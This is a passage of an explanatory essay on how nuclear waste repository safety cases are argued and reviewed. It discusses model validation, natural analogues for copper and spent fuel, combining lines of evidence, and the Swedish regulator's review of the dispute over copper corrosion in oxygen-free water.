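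Konikow had already examined such a case in central Arizona. Modelers had fitted a groundwater model to about 40 years of records, from 1923 to 1964, and used it to forecast the next ten years. When he compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells, the predicted fall in water levels was too large by 22 meters on average, partly because people had pumped less water than the modelers expected. But the pattern of errors from place to place did not match the errors in pumping, so the model probably had other faults.

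Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz extended the argument to all the earth sciences in a 1994 paper in *Science*. They wrote that natural systems are open and that nobody knows all the conditions that affect them. A model may match the data because two errors cancel out. Successful tests can confirm a model to some degree, but calling it "validated" suggests to the public that it is true. They thought models were most useful for challenging existing ideas and showing where more research is needed.

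These critics are right as a matter of logic, and a million-year forecast is almost impossible to test. Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft that engineers do not need certainty, because testing a model against new data can give them enough confidence to act. The department said that its Yucca Mountain results are "not predictions but are cautious and reasonable estimates". Ewing and Grambow (2025), in *Final thoughts*, concede that even specialists have little confidence that dose calculations are realistic. They argue that people can still trust the calculations enough as bounds for a regulator to judge compliance.

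This reply is good where the bound follows from a simple fact. For example, copper cannot corrode faster than sulfide arrives, and a repository cannot release more plutonium than it holds. SKB's case that assumes the clay gives no protection from the first day onward provides another such bound. A regulator also has to choose between real options, including leaving the waste in surface storage, and a rough bound can be enough to do so.

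But a bound is reliable only if the analysts left out nothing important and each assumption errs in the direction they think it does. Bredehoeft later reviewed a range of groundwater studies and estimated that in 20 to 30 percent of them, new data had forced the modelers to change their basic picture of the system. Running a model 300 times with different inputs doesn't protect against this kind of error, because every run uses the same basic picture. Comparing it with another team's model helps a little more. The department cited a model by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, whose results suggested that the department's dose estimates were too high, but both teams relied on much the same knowledge of the mountain.

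The margin below the limit therefore matters more than the precision of the calculated dose. A calculated dose at a sixtieth of the limit leaves room for substantial mistakes, but at nine-tenths of the limit, nearly everything in the calculation would have had to be right for the repository to comply.

### Conditions the calculation relies on

Performance assessment depends on known laws. Radioactive decay, diffusion and the chemistry of copper and sulfide work the same way in the year 50,000 as they do now, so analysts can apply them to periods nobody will observe. If the laws changed or were unknown, the results of repeated sampling would only reflect the analysts' guesses.

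The rates in those laws also have to be measurable. Scientists can measure how much sulfide the groundwater at Forsmark contains and how quickly atoms diffuse through clay. They have much less evidence about how often volcanic intrusions occur or how long a titanium shield will last, so those parts of the argument are weaker.

Finally, analysts have to know whether an assumption raises or lowers the calculated dose or risk. Assuming that the metal tubes around the fuel provide no protection can only raise the calculated dose. The effect of assuming more water is harder to judge, because water carries waste away faster but also dilutes it. Using a wide range for an uncertain date can lower the calculated risk, even though it acknowledges the uncertainty. For assumptions like the last two, analysts have to run the calculation with each alternative before they can call either one pessimistic.

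## Learning from old objects and natural deposits

The calculations for Forsmark and Yucca Mountain apply rates measured over months or years to periods of up to a million years. Some of the same processes have already run for that long in nature. Uranium ore has lain in wet rock for more than a billion years, and sheets of copper in English mudstone since the age of the dinosaurs. Repository scientists call these natural analogues, old deposits or buried objects whose known history bears on a process in the repository. *The potential of natural analogues in assessing systems for deep disposal*, published in 1984 by the Swiss waste organization Nagra, described their main value as letting scientists extrapolate from short experiments with more confidence.

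Analogues also involve amounts of material that no laboratory can handle. For example, cement in a repository will make nearby groundwater alkaline, which could damage the bentonite. Laboratory tests usually expose a small amount of clay to an unrealistically large volume of alkaline water. In Cyprus, similar water has been in contact with hundreds of tonnes of natural bentonite for 100,000 to a million years. *Natural analogues* (2015), a review of the field, reports that the clay there has reacted very little.

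### Uranium ore in place of spent fuel

Spent fuel is mostly uranium dioxide. The ore mineral uraninite has nearly the same composition and the same crystal structure, so old uraninite gives some idea of how fuel would hold up after water got into a canister.

The most unusual deposit is at Oklo in Gabon. In 1972, French analysts noticed that uranium from the mine there contained slightly too little uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily in a reactor. The missing uranium-235 had split in a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so at that time it made up about 3.7 percent of natural uranium, similar to its share in modern reactor fuel, compared with 0.7 percent today. Oklo had enough ore in one place, and enough water to slow the neutrons, for the reaction to start by itself and continue on and off for hundreds of thousands of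 years.

These natural reactors produced plutonium and fission products with no canister around them. Nearly all of those atoms have since decayed, but they left stable atoms in unusual proportions, which geochemists can use to work out where the originals were. Technetium-99, for instance, decays to ruthenium-99. Most of the plutonium decayed inside the uraninite where it formed. Much of the iodine and cesium escaped, as did the gases krypton and xenon, and some technetium moved into the rock nearby. These findings broadly agree with performance assessments, which also assume that plutonium moves slowly and iodine moves easily.

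Oklo differs from a deep repository mainly in being shallow, and a lot of oxygen-rich water has flowed through it in recent times. That makes it hard to tell whether an element left while the natural reactors were running or long afterwards. To apply the results to a deep repository with slow-moving, oxygen-free water, scientists have to reconstruct Oklo's past water flow and chemistry, often without knowing the starting conditions.

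Cigar Lake in Saskatchewan, Canada, is a better match for depth. Its ore is about 1.3 billion years old and lies more than 400 meters down in water-bearing sandstone, with a layer of clay around it. Hot water dissolved a little of the uraninite early on and altered some of it to another uranium mineral. *Natural analogues* reports no sign that oxygen is dissolving the uraninite under present conditions, which supports the claim that uranium dioxide is stable in oxygen-poor water. But no chain reaction took place there, so the ore lacks the high concentrations of fission products found in spent fuel. It therefore gives little evidence about iodine and cesium, some of which would leave a damaged canister first.

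### Old copper

Engineers have used copper for only a few thousand years, but metallic copper also occurs naturally. At Littleham Cove in Devon, England, sheets of nearly pure copper up to 4 millimeters thick lie in mudstone. Antoni Milodowski and colleagues describe them in a paper in SKB's *Nuclear Waste Containment Materials* (2001). The copper bends around harder lumps in the rock, so it must have formed before the weight of later sediment compacted the mud, at least 176 million years ago. Its corrosion products also formed before the mud was compacted. The sheets kept 30 to 80 percent of their original thickness, and Milodowski and colleagues found no sign that they corroded further until erosion exposed the rock, probably within the last few thousand years.

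It is tempting to turn this into a corrosion rate. Suppose a sheet was once 5 millimeters thick and lost 70 percent of that, or 3.5 millimeters. Spread over 176 million years, the loss is

3.5 mm ÷ 176 million years ≈ 0.02 nanometers per year

and the 50-millimeter shell of a KBS-3 canister would last 2.5 billion years. But the corrosion happened early, and nobody knows how long it took. If it took 100,000 years, the rate was 35 nanometers a year and the shell would last about 1.4 million years. If it took 10,000 years, the shell would last only about 140,000. The sheets are good evidence that corrosion can almost stop once compact clay surrounds the metal, but they give no usable rate for the period before that. Nobody had measured how easily water moves through the mudstone either, and its water may have differed from a repository's.

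The copper at Hyrkkölä in southwestern Finland lies in granite, as the planned canisters would. *Complementary considerations in the safety case for the deep repository at Olkiluoto* dates its formation to between 1.75 and 1.2 billion years ago. In one fracture, *New data on the Hyrkkoelae native copper mineralization* (1999) reports grains up to 1 millimeter across with rims of copper oxide 0.01 to 0.1 millimeters thick. In other fractures, copper sulfide occurs alongside the metal, which matters because sulfide is the main threat to SKB's canisters. But the groundwater at Hyrkkölä now contains oxidants that a repository should lack, and the copper has been exposed to different kinds of water over time.

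In *Native copper as a natural analogue for copper canisters*, Marcos examined about a dozen rock samples and found no significant alteration of the metal, though the oldest, at over a billion years, had small corrosion cracks. She found that copper is stable in roughly neutral groundwater that is low in oxygen and dissolved salt, especially chloride. Forsmark meets only some of these conditions. According to *An update of the state-of-the-art report on the corrosion of copper* (King, Lilja and colleagues, 2010), the groundwater there is expected to be oxygen-free and close to neutral, but to contain 95 to 6,900 milligrams of chloride per liter soon after closure. The upper figure is about a third of the level in the ocean.

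A bronze cannon has a much shorter but better known history. It sank in the Baltic with the Swedish warship *Kronan* in 1676 and stood upright in tightly packed clay full of seawater. *A 17th Century Bronze Cannon as Analogue for Radioactive Waste Disposal* (Hallberg, Östlund and Wadsten, 1987) compares the cannon in clay with a copper canister in bentonite. The corrosion rate usually quoted for the cannon is about 0.15 micrometers a year, or less than a twentieth of a millimeter in three centuries. At that rate, the canister's shell would last about 330,000 years.

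That is well short of a million years, but the sediment around the cannon contained more oxygen than a repository should. The cannon is also made of bronze, which contains tin. Its corrosion rate might serve as a rough upper limit for a canister's, but only if the other differences, such as the amount of sulfide, would not make the canister corrode faster.

### Peña Blanca and Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain needed a different analogue because its waste would sit in damp rock open to the air. The US Department of Energy chose Nopal I, an abandoned uranium mine in the Peña Blanca region of northern Mexico. *The Peña Blanca Natural Analogue Performance Assessment Model*, by Saulnier and Statham, describes both sites as having a dry climate, fractured volcanic rock over limestone or similar rock, and uranium oxide above the water table, exposed to oxygen.

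The uranium ore at Peña Blanca is about 32 million years old. It formed in oxygen-poor conditions and began to oxidize about three million years ago, according to Levy, Goldstein and colleagues in *Peña Blanca Natural Analogue Project*. Since then, most of the original uraninite has turned into other uranium minerals, and the rest survives only where hard silica encases it. Water that seeps into the mine near the ore still picks up 0.7 to 422 parts per billion of uranium.

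The site therefore shows what can happen to fuel after its container fails in this kind of rock. It provides no evidence of how long a nickel-alloy package or a titanium shield would last, and Yucca Mountain's safety depended mostly on those barriers lasting. The ore also lacked the heat and intense radiation of fresh waste.

### Supplying a number

In *Alternate source term models for Yucca Mountain performance assessment*, Murphy and Codell used uranium ore at Peña Blanca, Mexico, to estimate how fast fuel might break down at Yucca Mountain. They took the highest steady rate at which the ore could have oxidized and scaled it up to the amount of uranium planned for the repository, which gave 22 kilograms a year. At that rate, 70,000 metric tons, roughly the planned amount, would take about three million years to oxidize.

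They put this figure into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's computer model and got lower doses than with rates from laboratory tests on spent fuel. This suggests the laboratory rates were cautious. But the estimate depends on when oxidation began. If the ore had oxidized over 300,000 years instead of three million, the rate would have been ten times as high. The method also assumes a steady rate, although uranium may have left in bursts separated by long quiet periods.

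Old iron objects provide a similar check on corrosion estimates for steel canisters. Nagra had assumed that steel would corrode 29 millimeters deep in a thousand years. It calculated a maximum of 10 millimeters from its studies of archaeological and natural iron, even though most of the objects came from places with more oxygen than a repository. A Japanese program had assumed 32 millimeters and calculated 15 from its own objects. Both results suggest that the assumptions were cautious, provided that the objects are a fair sample.

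### Testing a model

An analogue can test a model more severely if the modelers make their prediction before they see the answer. For example, geochemists can use the main chemistry of a natural water to predict how much uranium or nickel it contains. If they see the measured amounts first, they can adjust the model until it fits, which was Konikow and Bredehoeft's complaint about groundwater models.

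Saulnier and Statham's model of Peña Blanca follows uranium from the ore down to the groundwater. The model's range of results included the uranium concentrations in the wells under the ore, and they concluded that performance assessment can predict how radioactive material moves from a source like this one. But they had set up and calibrated the model with measurements from the site, including uranium data, so the match with the wells was a weak test of its ability to predict.

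The model also predicted 0.028 parts per billion of technetium-99 in the groundwater directly beneath the ore. Two laboratories found none, though they could have detected about 0.00006 parts per billion, so the prediction was at least 450 times too high. An overestimate is the safer error for a repository, but the model was still wrong about how much technetium the ore produced, how much it released or where it went. Pockets of oxygen-poor rock may have trapped the technetium on the way down.

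The agreement on uranium may also be partly a coincidence. Levy and colleagues found uranium minerals less than a million years old about 100 meters below the main ore and only 30 meters above the water table. One well contained far more uranium than the others even though it did not pass through the ore. If some of the uranium in the groundwater comes from this deeper rock, the model produced the right concentrations while leaving out one of the sources.

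Swiss scientists had a more encouraging result at Mont Terri, an underground laboratory in clay rock. They measured chloride and helium in the water in the rock's pores across the whole formation. A model using diffusion rates from small laboratory samples reproduced the pattern well when the modelers assumed that water began flowing through the rock layer above the clay 6.5 million years ago and through the one below 0.5 million years ago. They chose those dates to fit the data, but both are plausible given how erosion exposed the area. The result suggests that diffusion rates measured on a piece of clay also hold for an entire formation.

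### Illustrating a point for the public

Other analogues mainly help people picture long periods. In *Natural and Anthropogenic Analogues for High-Level Nuclear Waste Disposal Repositories*, a review for the Canadian regulator, Fayek and Brown (2015) treat human-made objects largely as non-technical illustrations and look to natural deposits for data. Posiva's *Safety case for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto* (2012) covers both kinds in a separate volume meant to increase confidence in the calculated results.

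One of Posiva's examples is a 2,100-year-old body from a Chinese tomb. The skin was still partly elastic and some of the joints could move, apparently because a thick layer of clay had kept air out of the coffin. The example makes it easy to imagine clay protecting something for a long time, but it is weak evidence about a repository, because the bentonite clay there is mainly meant to stop water flowing past the canister, and the tomb's clay was a different kind.

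The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent two years doing fieldwork among the Finnish experts who prepared this safety case to learn how working with such long periods affected their view of the world. Both the experts and some of their critics warned him not to take archaeological analogues too literally. Some people he describes thought a cannon in the sea and a canister in granite were too different to compare reasonably. Ialenti leaves that question to specialists and is more interested in whether analogues can teach people to think further ahead. His account suggests that the experts knew the limits of these comparisons, but it does not show how much the comparisons influenced their confidence.

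A vivid example can convince people of more than it supports. Participants in a forum summarized by NEA (2008) agreed that analogues need sound science behind them and cannot meet every need in communicating with the public. Ewing and Grambow complain that arguments about how long the waste material itself will last often serve public relations more than science. Alexander, Uroić and Veinović (2022), in *Use of natural analogues to support the safety case*, say that safety cases often overlook analogues, partly because much of the older data was only qualitative.

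### Missing failures

People can study only what has lasted. Suppose someone buried 100 iron plates a thousand years ago, each 10 millimeters thick. Half of them lie in dry soil and lose 5 micrometers a year. The other half lie in wet soil, lose 20 micrometers a year and are gone after 500 years. An archaeologist who digs up the remaining plates will measure a rate of 5 micrometers a year, although the average for all 100 plates was 12.5. This is survivorship bias, and museums make it worse by keeping the best-preserved objects. Fayek and Brown warn that corrosion rates based only on museum pieces may be too low to be cautious.

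Studies of natural copper can also miss the metal that corroded away. The smallest grains at Hyrkkölä had turned entirely to oxide, so a study that measured only the remaining metal would have missed them. Marcos's samples also all contained copper that had survived. Most copper in the earth's crust is in sulfide minerals, but most of that copper was probably never metal, so it doesn't give a failure rate either.

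One reply is that a single survivor can support a modest claim. The copper at Littleham Cove shows that copper in clay does not always corrode away within a million years. It does not show that 6,000 canisters will all last that long, or even that most of them will. A safety case needs evidence about how often copper fails, so scientists have to count the failures too.

When Roman soldiers abandoned the fortress of Inchtuthil in Scotland, they buried hundreds of thousands of iron nails in a pit. The outer nails rusted into a solid crust, but many of those inside stayed in good condition because the rusting iron around them used up the oxygen. Archaeologists found the whole hoard, so they could compare badly corroded nails with well-preserved ones. The preserved body found at Mawangdui in China is less reassuring, because neither of the other two tombs at the site contained one.

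A second objection is that nuclear organizations choose cases that make repositories look safe. They fund much of the research, including SKB's funding of the work at Littleham Cove. The best reply is to look deliberately for unfavorable analogues, where a material broke down or radioactive elements escaped. Peña Blanca is one, since most of its original ore mineral is gone. Another is Bangombé, near Oklo, where weathering has heavily altered a natural reactor only about 12 meters below the surface.

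At Maqarin in Jordan, scientists found that alkaline water from natural cement minerals had dissolved parts of the surrounding rock, deposited new minerals and changed the paths of the groundwater. This analogue exposed a gap in the safety argument instead of supporting it. *Natural analogues* notes that no safety assessment had dealt with these effects in detail by 2015 and says future assessments of repositories containing a lot of cement should do so.

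Uncertain history is harder to overcome. Saulnier and Statham gave the age of the Peña Blanca ore as about 8 million years, but later direct dating put it at 32 million, give or take 8 million. This error mattered little because the estimate for the start of oxidation stayed at around three million years. At Littleham Cove, however, the start of corrosion has no good date, and measuring the remaining metal more carefully would not provide one.

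### A test for any analogue

Before relying on an analogue, an assessor can ask whether it involves the same mechanism as the repository, has a known history and comparable conditions, and comes from a fair sample that includes failures. The table shows the answers for the main cases.

| Analogue | Same mechanism | Known history | Comparable conditions | Fair sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo | Yes, for the movement of fission products | Unclear when each element left | Shallower, with more oxygen | Several reactors, but only those that escaped erosion |
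| Cigar Lake | Yes for uranium dioxide, no for fission products | Fairly good | Deep, with little oxygen | One well-preserved deposit |
| Littleham Cove | Yes, for copper in clay | Good after the mud compacted, poor before | Partly unknown | Surviving sheets only |
| Hyrkkölä | Yes, for copper in granite | Poor | More oxidizing now | Includes some fully corroded grains |
| *Kronan* cannon | Partly, because it is bronze | Good, but only 300 years | More oxygen | One object |
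| Peña Blanca | Yes for fuel, no for packages | Approximate | Similar rock and climate, without the heat | One deposit, mostly altered |

None of these cases passes every part of the test. A difference in conditions does the least harm when its direction is clear, as when an object survives in surroundings that were harsher in every relevant way. An unfair sample is more serious because it nearly always makes the material look more durable than it is. A gap in the history may not undermine a claim about survival, but it rules out a reliable rate.

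## Combining several lines of evidence

No single calculation, experiment or sample of old copper can show that a repository will stay safe for a million years. Operators therefore combine several kinds of evidence, hoping that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. This works less well if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Five kinds of evidence

The Nuclear Energy Agency calls this approach "multiple lines of evidence". Detailed models of releases and doses usually get the most attention, because most national rules set numerical limits on dose or risk. Simple bounding calculations, such as estimating the most copper that the supply of sulfide could corrode, need much less information. Natural analogues show how similar materials have fared over periods too long for any experiment.

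Operators also compare the repository with natural radioactivity. For example, they can calculate how much radioactive material would leave the rock each year and how much local groundwater already carries. Like Finland's caps on releases, this avoids assumptions about future diets and wells. The comparison shows how large a release is relative to natural levels, but it does not prove that the release is harmless, because natural radioactivity does some harm too.

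The last line of evidence is the quality of the site and design. Old, stable rock with slow groundwater leaves fewer ways for a repository to fail, so the safety argument depends less on the models being right.

According to the guide, the emphasis should change over time. While the canisters are whole, the evidence about the metal matters most. Once they may have failed, the argument depends more on how slowly the fuel dissolves and the groundwater moves, and later on how far the waste has decayed. A safety case with five lines of evidence may therefore have only two or three that apply to any given period.

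### Statements of confidence

According to Posiva's *Interim Summary Report of the Safety Case 2009* (2010), a safety case substantiates both the repository's safety and the experts' level of confidence in it. Posiva wrote that analogues for the durability of the materials gave it high confidence, in the volume of its 2012 safety case on analogues and other hard-to-quantify evidence. SKB was more reserved, concluding that analogue studies had produced more qualitative than quantitative results.

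In its 2011 assessment for Forsmark, SKB concluded that its confidence was "sufficient for the decision at hand", which was whether to apply for a license, because it had investigated the site thoroughly from the surface and had shown that it could make the barriers to specification. It added that after decades of research in several countries, new phenomena had rarely turned up in recent years, that experts had reviewed the scientific basis, and that SKB had followed a systematic method with documented quality checks.

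Most of these reasons concern how well SKB did its work. Good work makes every line of evidence more credible, but all of these reasons could be true even if the whole profession had overlooked something. SKB also noted that simple models often closely reproduced the results of its detailed ones. Since both used the same input data, the match is good evidence against programming errors but no evidence that the inputs are right.

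SKB added that its calculations overestimate the risk because they use pessimistic assumptions. The Nuclear Energy Agency accepts cautious assumptions as an argument for safety, but warns that readers may also take them as a sign of how little the operator knows.

### Several barriers or several arguments

Having several barriers is different from having several arguments, though the two are easy to confuse. The clay and rock are there in case the copper fails. If an argument about the copper fails, the copper itself is unchanged, but people have less reason to trust it.

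At Gorleben, a former candidate site in Germany, several arguments support one main barrier, the salt dome. Tiny pockets of brine and gas, along with the pattern of bromine in the salt, indicate that the inner salt has had no contact with outside water for more than 200 million years. The salt contains very little water. It also closes its own cracks, as researchers found around a 90-year-old tunnel in a salt mine. If geologists had misread the brine pockets, the evidence from the tunnel would still be valid.

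SKB's "what if" cases for Forsmark involve several barriers but rely on one main argument. Assuming a large hole in all 6,000 canisters from the start, SKB calculated a peak dose of about 0.7 millisieverts a year, about 50 times the Swedish risk limit. When SKB also assumed that the clay was missing, the peak was about 4 millisieverts a year, even though the rock's ability to retain radioactive material still lowered the doses about a hundredfold. These results show that the design does not depend on a single barrier. But they all come from the same set of models, so if the models made the fuel dissolve too slowly, all the calculated doses would be too low.

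### How much a second argument adds

Suppose a repository is unsafe, and each of two lines of evidence has a 10 percent chance of looking reassuring anyway. If the two are independent, the chance that both look reassuring is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

Now suppose that half of each line's error comes from one shared assumption. There is a 5 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case both lines mislead. When it is true, each line still has a 5.3 percent chance of misleading for reasons of its own, which keeps its total at 10 percent. The chance that both mislead is then

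0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about five times the figure for independent lines. A third line with the same weakness would lower it only to 0.050. Checking the shared assumption would help much more. If the check reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that both lines mislead would fall to about 0.013.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the repository is unsafe. Suppose also that a safe repository would always produce reassuring evidence. One reassuring line of evidence lowers the assessor's probability to 2.4 percent. A second lowers it to 0.25 percent if it is independent of the first, but only to 1.3 percent if it relies on the shared assumption.

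In software safety, a multi-legged argument is a case that supports the same claim with several separate arguments. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, used one for the software that shuts down the reactor. One leg concerned the quality of the development process, and the other, tests and analysis of the finished program.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg can add. They separated two sources of doubt about a claim. Let α be the doubt that remains because the evidence is limited, and let p be the chance that the assumptions behind the evidence are false. If they cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

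α(1 − p) + p

For example, 4,603 demands without a failure support 99 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, so α is 0.01. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the tests do not represent real use, the bound on total doubt is about 2 percent. More testing can reduce α but cannot bring this bound below 1 percent.

A second leg can reduce the doubt that comes from the assumptions. If r is the chance that the assumptions behind both legs are false, and two sound legs count for no more than one, the doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. Bloomfield and Littlewood set α and p both to 0.1, which gives 19 percent doubt for a single leg. A second leg lowers the doubt to 10.9 percent when r is 0.01, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, and to 14.5 percent when r is 0.05. When r is 0.1, the doubt stays at 19 percent.

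They considered independence unlikely in practice. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they would have reason to think that they had misunderstood the system in other ways too, including ways that affect the other leg of the argument. Even physics has had this problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, although teams around the world were checking one another's results.

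### When a second argument lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second favorable result to a safety argument does not always help. They modeled a safety system that is supposed to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg, or line of evidence, is a long series of tests without a failure. The second is a mathematical proof, known as verification, that the program matches its specification.

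Both the proof and the testing can mislead. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. The oracle, the method of judging whether each test result is right, may miss failures. These two problems are likely to occur together, because engineers who misunderstood what the system should do may have made the same mistake in the specification and the oracle.

In one of their examples, either leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt, and using both cuts it to 4.5 percent, though multiplying the doubts would have suggested 1.4 percent. In another example, the assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the claim. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96 percent. With both, confidence is only 96.7 percent, so adding the successful proof to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold.

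This happens because the assessor in the example gives the program less than a 1 percent chance of being flawless. A proof would almost never succeed for a flawed program if the specification were correct, but the model includes the cautious assumption that it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore unlikely unless the specification is wrong, so it raises the assessor's probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04 percent after the tests to 3.7 percent. A wrong specification probably means a faulty oracle too, so the tests also lose much of their value.

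Similarly, if a repository's reviewers expected a few dozen flawed welds among 6,000 canisters and the scanner found none, they might reasonably doubt the scanner, including its earlier results.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that this often happens in practice. The beliefs in their example are rather extreme, since the assessor starts almost certain that the specification is right, and they leave open whether real experts would hold such beliefs. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence. But their result shows that more favorable evidence does not always make a safety case stronger. Barriers are different, because a system that works as long as either of two parts works is never less reliable than the better part.

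### Oxygen-free groundwater as a shared assumption

Several lines of evidence for the safety of the Finnish and Swedish repositories depend on the groundwater around the canisters containing no dissolved oxygen. SKB's long-term corrosion calculation depends on this condition when it treats sulfide as the main threat to the copper, and so does the chemical argument that copper is stable in deep groundwater. The claim that the fuel dissolves very slowly also requires water with little oxygen, and the uranium ore at Cigar Lake supports that claim only because the water there is low in oxygen too.

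If oxygen reached the canisters, it could speed up copper corrosion and then the breakdown of the fuel inside. Two barriers, as well as several arguments, therefore depend on the assumption that oxygen will not reach the canisters. SKB's "what if" cases do not test this assumption because they keep the groundwater chemistry favorable.

Other lines of evidence do not depend on whether the groundwater carries oxygen. Groundwater ages can show that water moves slowly in either case, and the comparison between spent fuel and uranium ore concerns the toxicity of the waste itself.

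The deep water at Forsmark is free of oxygen now, but it is harder to know whether it will stay that way during an ice age, when oxygen-rich meltwater may flow down through fractures. Minerals in the rock would then have to use up the oxygen on the way. Geologists can look for evidence of this from past ice ages. Pyrite, an iron sulfide, breaks down in water containing oxygen, so old pyrite on the walls of a deep fracture suggests that little oxygen has come that way. This evidence doesn't involve copper, so it is a useful check on the arguments about copper.

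Another way to test the assumption is to drop it and repeat the calculation. SKB's *Post-closure safety for SFR, the final repository for short-lived radioactive waste* (2023) includes such a scenario for another repository at Forsmark. Only the method applies to copper canisters, not the result, because that repository holds different waste and relies heavily on concrete.

### Evidence chosen after the conclusion

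An operator that already believes its repository is safe may also look for supporting evidence and leave out the rest. Suppose the repository is unsafe and each of ten independent lines of evidence has an even chance of looking reassuring. An operator that publishes only five reassuring lines appears to have strong evidence, because the chance that five lines chosen in advance would all look reassuring is about 3 percent. But the chance that at least five of the ten would look reassuring is 62 percent.

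The Nuclear Energy Agency answers this concern by telling developers to discuss and analyze any evidence that does not support the safety case, and to acknowledge weaknesses readily. If the evidence does not give developers enough confidence, the agency expects them to keep working before they present a case.

This is a good rule, but it relies on developers to look for unfavorable evidence and report it. The rule also means that a published safety case will nearly always end with a statement of confidence, because a developer without that confidence would not have presented it. When SKB updated its analysis for Forsmark, it reported the same main conclusion with more data behind it. One would expect this if the repository is safe, but also if SKB mostly collected data that supported that conclusion.

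Fixed procedures protect better because they leave less room for choice. SKB's reports on individual processes have a set heading for natural analogues, which makes it harder to mention analogues only where they help. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) include a deliberate search for objections among four ways to judge a case; the others are its logic, its probabilities and the risks that remain. An operator could go further by writing down, before a study begins, which results would count against the repository.

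### What each line would show if the repository were unsafe

A reviewer can ask what each line of evidence would have shown if the repository were unsafe. A result that would have been the same whether or not the repository was safe adds almost nothing to the safety argument. The reviewer can then ask what the remaining lines have in common. The table applies both questions to the possibility that groundwater corrodes through many copper canisters much earlier than SKB expects.

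| Line of evidence | What it would show if many canisters were going to fail early | What it shares with other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated corrosion rate | A high rate if the cause were sulfide or fast-flowing water, but nothing unusual if it were an unknown reaction | Oxygen-free water and the groundwater model |
| Simple models that match the detailed ones | Probably the same match | All the input data |
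| Old copper found in rock | Much the same, because copper that corroded away is hard to find | The assumption that its water resembled the repository's |
| Groundwater ages | Young water, if fast flow were the cause | Little with the chemistry of copper |
| Comparison with uranium ore | The same result, because it concerns the waste and not the canister | Almost nothing |

The comparison with uranium ore is the most independent line of evidence in the table, but it gives no information about whether the canisters will last. The corrosion calculation is much more informative but shares more of its assumptions with the other lines. A reviewer therefore cannot judge a safety case by counting its lines of evidence, or even by counting the independent ones.

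Combining lines of evidence works best when they come from different methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. Repository programs can often arrange this. For example, dating groundwater and measuring corrosion rely on different instruments and theories, so an error in one result need not affect the other. People must also be able to find out what the lines have in common. A written list of assumptions helps, but it will leave out any that nobody has noticed.

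## How repository arguments were challenged, reviewed and revised

A list of assumptions leaves out whatever its authors failed to notice, so repository programs also have outsiders examine the safety case. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) received SKB's application for Forsmark in March 2011 and took almost seven years to reach a recommendation. Strömberg and Dverstorp (2014), who worked on the review at the authority, describe it in *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*. The authority hired about 30 outside experts or organizations, who did almost half of the reviewing. The reviewers first read the case broadly for gaps and tried to reproduce SKB's dose calculations, then turned to about 30 narrower questions. By early 2014 they had sent SKB about 60 requests for information. Some were only for clarification, but a few were for new research on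 the copper canister.

The authority's staff graded each problem they found as red if it could decide the outcome alone, yellow if it could do so together with others, and green if it was not critical. Reviewers had to discuss an issue with colleagues before marking it red. This keeps specialists from overrating their own subject, though it can also weaken an objection that only one person is qualified to make.

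### Whether copper corrodes in pure water

The best-known dispute in the Swedish review was about copper. Copper tarnishes in air because it reacts with oxygen. In water that contains no dissolved oxygen, it would have to take oxygen from the water molecules and release hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

This reaction needs about 91 kilojoules of energy per mole, and it stops once a minute amount of hydrogen has built up. At 25 °C, it stops at a hydrogen pressure of about

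e^(−91,000 ÷ (8.314 × 298)) ≈ 10^−16 bar

which is lower than the pressure in a good laboratory vacuum. According to the accepted chemistry, copper in pure, oxygen-free water should therefore hardly corrode at all.

In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist in Stockholm, reported that copper in such water gave off measurable amounts of hydrogen. He published further results with Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Wikmark in 2007. They used two chambers separated by a thin sheet of palladium, a metal that lets hydrogen through but blocks other gases. The copper sat in water on one side, and a gauge on the other recorded the hydrogen pressure, which leveled off far above the accepted value. Hultquist also kept copper in sealed flasks of water for about 15 years. The copper corroded visibly in a flask with a palladium seal, which let hydrogen escape, but not in one with a platinum seal, which kept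 it in. The group proposed that the copper was forming a little-known compound with oxygen and hydrogen.

A few other researchers, including two whose work the Swedish regulator published, reported results that seemed to support the group's findings. If the group was right, copper in the repository would keep corroding for as long as hydrogen could escape.

A team at Uppsala University repeated the two-chamber experiment for SKB. Steel contains hydrogen, so they first baked the chambers to drive some of it out. They detected no high hydrogen pressures, and when they let any hydrogen escape, they found no copper oxide either. Separately, the company Micans put pieces of copper in glass tubes of oxygen-free water. Scratched pieces gave off a lot of hydrogen at first but soon stopped. Copper of the kind planned for the canisters also gave off hydrogen, which Micans attributed to gas already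 trapped in the metal.

The regulator asked John Scully, a corrosion scientist at the University of Virginia, and Timothy Hicks, a consultant, to assess this work. Scully, Hicks and colleagues (2019) report in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* that nobody had reproduced the high pressures. SKB attributed the earlier results to hydrogen from the steel and air leaking into the equipment, and the two reviewers found no clear evidence against this explanation. They acknowledged that many measurements were close to the instruments' detection limit.

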